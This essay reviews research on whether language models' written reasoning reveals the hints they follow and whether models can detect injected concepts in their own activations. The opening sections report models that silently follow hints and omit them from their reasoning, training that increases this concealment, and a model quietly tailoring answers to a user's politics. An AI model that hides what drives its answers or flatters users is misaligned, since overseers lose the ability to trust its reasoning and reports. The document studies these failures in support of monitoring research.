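Defenders of written reasoning argue that a model can't leave out steps it needs to write down to reach its answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with experiments on Google's Gemini models. They distinguished reasoning that justifies an answer the model already has from reasoning that computes the answer. When the reasoning computes the answer, the model can't reach it in a single pass through its layers, so some of the work has to appear in the text.

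They tested this with hints that a model has to decode. Dhoot and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on their 11 models, used rules such as "(D × V + X) mod 4", where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. D is 3, V is 21 and X is 23, so the sum is 63 + 23 = 86. Dividing 86 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. If a model writes out this calculation, that is evidence that it was working on the hint.

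With these hints, silent following fell close to chance for most models. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints on 38% of questions but harder ones on only 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but it almost always wrote out the calculation. The main exception was a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, at 17%, though it received a somewhat different kind of hint.

This supports the defenders, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations. The models may have been unable to decode the hint without writing, or less willing to follow it once they had to think about it. The standard for counting a hint as acknowledged also differed between the two kinds. A simple hint counted only if the reasoning referred to the supplied answer or openly relied on it. A harder one counted if the model carried out the calculation, whether or not it said that this had decided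 its answer. If the model didn't say so, readers would have to guess why the calculation was there, though they would probably guess correctly.

Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy at decoding hints with and without reasoning. For hints that involved multiplying numbers of several digits, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but raised that of Claude Opus 4.8, which could do most of these multiplications without writing them out, by at most 12. Most models could solve short logic puzzles without writing, but one of OpenAI's smaller models could not. A calculation that one model has to write out may therefore be absent from another's written reasoning.

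Models often wrote out the steps even when they didn't need to. The share of silent following was 30% or less for every combination of model and hint type, even where the model could decode the hint immediately. The researchers suspect that training has made this a habit, and further training could weaken it. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

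The defenders' argument is most convincing for long calculations, where the text has to contain the intermediate results. It is much less reassuring about influences that require no calculation. A model can simply make its answer about refugees more agreeable to a conservative user, just as a shopper can simply prefer the stockings on the right.

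## Can a language model detect its own internal states?

A model that makes its answer more agreeable to a conservative user may write nothing about doing so, because it had nothing to calculate. It might still be able to report the influence when asked, if it can detect what is happening in its own activations. Someone with access to those activations can test this by inserting something very similar to a particular thought and asking the model whether it noticed, which nobody can do with a person.

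### How concept injection works

Lindsey calls his method concept injection. He first finds a pattern of activations that stands for a concept, such as bread. To do this, he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the model replies. He then records the activations for other words in the same way and subtracts their average from the bread activations, which removes what the prompts have in common.

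Suppose a layer produced only three activations, although even small models have thousands. If they were (4, 1, 7) for bread and (1, 2, 5) on average for other words, the pattern for bread would be (3, −1, 2). Lindsey multiplies this pattern by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations while the model processes an unrelated prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the pattern and α for the strength. At a strength of 2, he would add (6, −2, 4). The text the model reads stays the same.

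In the prompt, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and is asked whether it detects one and what it is about. A second model grades the answer. To succeed, the first model must answer coherently, say that it detects an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because a model could otherwise succeed by noticing the concept in its own text. In one trial, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then changed its answer.

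Lindsey also asks the question when he has injected nothing. A model that always said "yes" would appear to detect every injection, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the commercial Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The 20% figure may slightly overstate the models' ability, since it is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, tried on 50 concepts. But a model is very unlikely to have reached 20% by guessing, because it also had to name the concept.

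If the injected pattern is too weak, the model doesn't notice it, and if it is too strong, the model may start talking about vegetables. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the injection had clearly affected it. In one such case, it added that the ocean remained calm.

Even a successful answer may be partly made up. When Lindsey injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting, and that this seemed "overly intense". Lindsey could check that the model had detected an injection and roughly identified the concept, but not the rest of the description, which the prompt may have encouraged.

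### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude says it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to |
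| Internality | The state affects the description directly, not through text the model has already written | A model sees that it keeps mentioning bread and concludes that it is preoccupied with bread |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while it describes that state | A model begins "I am thinking about", and an injected impulse supplies the word "love" |

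The yes-or-no question is meant to help with the fourth criterion. An injected pattern for bread should make the model more likely to say "bread", but it is less obvious why it should also make "yes" more likely. Lindsey argues that the model must first have registered that something unusual was present. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he has not shown that the model internally represents something unusual being present.

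Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant it, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect.

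So the model seems to have checked the reply against its earlier activations, even though its explanation was false. This test worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, and was not effective at the layer that worked best for the first test. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms, in which case success on one test is only weak evidence of success on another.

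### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 31.7% of Llama's were claims to have detected a thought. There were no false alarms in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. But the answers named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Claude's 20% should be compared with these lower figures, because Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it named the concept.

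Of the wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect wrong answers closer to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

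They found further evidence by changing the experiment. When they put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, Qwen became up to 18 percentage points better at naming the concept but at most 11 points better at noticing the injection. When they stopped injecting the pattern as Qwen began its answer, it noticed the injection about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially if they had injected the pattern at a later layer. Correct names also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. A model may name the concept correctly because the continuing injection makes that word more likely, not because it has identified the thought.

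Lederman and Mahowald compare the models' reports with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the reports combine a real signal that something has happened with a made-up account of what it was. The comparison is only partly right, because Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know what they are feeling and thinking about but not what caused it, whereas these models often failed to identify what the thought was about.

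Some of the detections may not be real either. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say "yes" when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought, so they concentrated on layers where its answers to the two questions differed. Even at one of these layers, the injected model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a tendency to agree doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But Lindsey's control for that tendency used unrelated yes-or-no questions, so it might have missed a tendency to say "yes" only to questions about strange experiences.

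### How the injection leads to a "yes"

If the models do detect something, it should be possible to find out how. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They approximated parts of the model with a separately trained network whose components, called features, are easier to interpret.

Researchers found features, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, become more active when the model's activations change in particular directions, and they reduce the activity of the gates. Each carrier has only a small effect, but when an injection activates enough of them, the gates no longer keep the answer at "no", and the model can answer "yes".

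To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but set the leading gates back to their normal activity. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates the activity an injection would have produced, without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25% of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on how well the model named the concept when they made it guess, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing and naming.

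In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that features from an approximation of a network may not match what the original network does. They studied the network's own attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They also replaced the open question with one that needs no grader. The model reads ten labelled words, and the researchers may inject a concept at one of them. The model has to give that word's label, or answer "none" if there was no injection. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own answer as evidence.

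Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights gave the correct label for the word that had received the injection 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. Changing the output of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers redirected these heads to a word that had not received the injection, the model most often gave that word's label.

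Those accuracy figures are for concepts that the models had already located well in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. In one, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. The study is better evidence about how models locate an injection than about how reliably they do it.

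### Helping models to report more

A model's ability to detect its own states depends heavily on its training. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested another model, OLMo, at successive stages of training and found that it began to tell the two situations apart only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on good answers alone did not have this effect. Dhoot and colleagues found that, after the same kind of paired training, a related model hid more of the hints it followed, so training can apparently improve one kind of self-report and make another worse.

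Training can also teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations a direction associated with refusing requests, the model detected injected concepts 63.8% of the time, up from 10.8%. It both detected the injection and named the concept 24.1% of the time, up from 4.6%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how common injections are. If half of all trials contain one, the altered model's "yes" is right about 90% of the time (63.8 ÷ (63.8 + 7.3) = 0.90). If one trial in 100 contains one, every 100 trials will produce an average of about 0.64 correct detections and 7.2 false alarms, so a "yes" is right only about 8% of the time. Someone using a model's reports to detect rare changes to its internal state might prefer the original model, which misses most injections but seldom raises a false alarm.

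Better instructions can improve detection without any change to the model. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts only during an earlier part of the conversation, so the model had to rely on stored results from that part. By default, the injection had hardly any effect on the answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might be able to access such results, the model detected 39.9% of the injections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. With a more poetic document, an injection made the model *less* likely to say "yes". The study used only nine concepts, but the result suggests that a low score on one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't detect anything.

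Researchers have also trained models to detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa's models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms, even though none of the concepts had appeared in training. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may give a model a new mechanism instead of revealing one it already had.

That warning applies less to another of Macar and colleagues' experiments, in which they trained only a single list of numbers and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points, still without false alarms. Because the list is the same whether or not a concept has been injected, it can't by itself distinguish the two cases. The rest of the network, whose weights had not changed, must do that.

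### Does noticing something odd count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests for privileged access, since an outsider reading the text cannot tell that anything has changed. They show that some other tests do not test for it. For example, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model labelled examples, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. But the sentences described acts such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her, and the groups largely matched the division between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The model could therefore predict the label by judging the act. When Singh and colleagues used groups that had no such meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

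One objection to concept injection is that introspection requires a second-order representation, a state that is about another of the model's states, as well as privileged access. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that detects only that something is unusual would therefore give the same answers as one that detects an intervention.

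To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They leave the activations alone but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. The prompt makes the model's state unusual using only ordinary text. They report that four models with public weights frequently called this an injection.

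The detailed results vary by model. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and few false alarms, but they also reported injections in gaslight trials when the only alternative was to say that nothing had happened. When the researchers added the option of saying that the prompt had manipulated the model, Llama still tended to choose injection and performed close to chance, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

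The two-option version seems a little unfair, because a prompt about an obsession with bread does change a model's activations, and "injection" may have been the closest answer available. The models' errors in the three-option version are harder to excuse, because anyone who read the conversation could have identified the manipulation in the prompt. But this also means that the models failed to use evidence that required no introspection. They may have understood the question poorly, and a model that can't recognise a manipulation it has just read about is not ideal for testing whether models can recognise one that doesn't appear in the text.

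Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect. They also point out that even a model that passed their test might not have a second-order representation. Suppose a program measures the overall size of a model's activations and prints "my activations were altered" whenever this exceeds a threshold. If injections usually make the activations larger, the program's reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state without going through any text, so they would meet Lindsey's first three criteria. But the program would only be detecting large activations, not monitoring the state as such.

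The example also weakens Lindsey's indirect argument for the fourth criterion. He argued that a model needs an extra step to get from an injected pattern to a "yes", but in the program that step only compares two numbers.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change, doesn't go through the model's text, and isn't simply the change translated into an answer. Much of what people call introspection may also be of this kind. Someone can feel that she is not quite herself without knowing why, and few people would deny that she has noticed something about her own mind.

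Singh and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a genuine monitor could represent a state correctly without representing its origin. A model could therefore fail the gaslight test and still introspect. The test challenges the more specific claim that models can detect when someone has intervened in their activations.

Gemma's mechanism also seems more complicated than a single threshold. If detection depended on one direction in the activations, the difference between two concepts might trigger it, but the opposite difference should not. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, Macar and colleagues found that both differences triggered detection 23% of the time. Many simple alarms, each sensitive to a different direction, might produce the same result, and this is similar to how they describe the evidence carriers. Their work therefore makes a single threshold unlikely, but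 it doesn't show that the model represents its own state.

The monitoring mechanism that Nichols and Stich propose for people puts a belief's content into the frame "I believe that ___", so its output is a statement about the belief. A model without second-order representations would lack such statements about its own states. The models in Lederman and Mahowald's study behaved more as if they had the frame "there is a thought about ___", and they often filled the blank with "apple". To show that a model has a second-order representation, researchers would need to find a part of the network that carries information about a state and show that they can change that part without changing the state. They could then test whether the model's reports follow the representation or the state.

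### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model's activations can contain information that is missing from its answers. In Lederman and Mahowald's study, Qwen and Llama often answered "no" after an injection. The researchers then applied the network's final step to the activations from the middle layers to see which answer they favoured. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used this method to look for traces of the injection.

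The final step helps explain what it means for a model to be able to put a representation into words. For each token, the network has a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by the corresponding activation and adds up the products. If the pattern for bread is (3, −1, 2) and the list for the token "bread" is (2, 0, 1), the total is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. If the list for "apple" is (0, 1, 1), the total is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. Because the total for "bread" is higher, this pattern would push the model towards saying "bread". Macar and colleagues measure how easily a model can verbalise a concept by taking the highest total among the different spellings of the concept's name.

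They also calculated the average difference between the patterns that Gemma detected often and those it detected rarely. Patterns further towards the "detected" side tended to be easier to verbalise, with a correlation of 0.61. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success with every category of concept. Zou and colleagues cite Gurnee and others (2026) on the more general question of which representations a model can verbalise.

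In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can detect internal changes that have no name. He altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion weights by setting some to zero, scaling them, adding noise, or replacing them, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The models scored 50.07% for telling altered runs from unaltered ones, on the same measure that gave Anna 80% and Ben 50% for knowing which of their answers were right. Ferrara's analysis suggests that any real advantage over guessing is smaller than 0.15 percentage points.

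In two of the models, the activations contained enough information for a simple classifier to tell altered runs from unaltered ones, with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. A version of one model that Ferrara had trained for the task answered correctly on all 200 test trials. He concludes that the models fail somewhere between the internal state and the report.

That seems right, but the classifier had learned from labelled examples what to look for, and the ordinary models had not. A doctor can learn about a patient's pancreas from a scan, but we wouldn't say the patient had failed to report what it shows. The classifier shows that the information exists, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network could use it.

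One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it was less confident when he had altered its activations. Given a random pair of runs, one altered and one not, choosing the less confident run would identify the altered one about 65% of the time. Similarly, in some choice blindness studies, people's pupils widened after switches that they didn't report. Both results show a response to the change, but not necessarily that the model or person detected it.

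### From small open models to large closed ones

Ferrara's result and Lindsey's are compatible, because their experiments differ in more than model size. Lindsey injected patterns that stand for concepts. When he injected random patterns into Opus 4.1, they had to be much stronger before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. Ferrara's changes may have been more like the random patterns. Small models don't always fail, since Zou and colleagues, who used concepts, got good results from models as small as some of Ferrara's.

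A larger model does not always do better. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, were also the most successful, but among his other models, success was not closely related to capability. Singh and colleagues remark that Llama 3.1 70B would appear considerably better at introspection than Claude on Lindsey's measure, which is a reason to doubt the measure if that result seems implausible.

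Failures in open models are therefore poor evidence about what a larger closed model can do, especially as prompts and training make so much difference. But if Lindsey's design can't distinguish an altered state from an unusual one, that is a problem however capable the model is. We don't know how Claude would respond to the gaslight condition, because Singh and colleagues couldn't test the model that Lindsey used. Only Anthropic can alter its activations.

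In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models did both much better than chance, so they could keep the injected concept separate from the text. However, he didn't ask them whether an unusual state had come from the text or from an injection, which is the question the open models got wrong.

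His models also predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he suggests that introspection may improve as models become more capable. A larger model might identify injected thoughts more reliably, or distinguish them from the effects of a prompt. It is less clear whether this would help with the answer about refugees. An injected thought about bread stands out because the conversation has nothing to do with bread. A user's politics are part of the conversation, and a model that has learned to agree with its users is in a normal state when it does so. If models detect injections because they are out of place, they may miss an influence like this one for much the same reason that a shopper doesn't notice that she prefers whatever is on the right.
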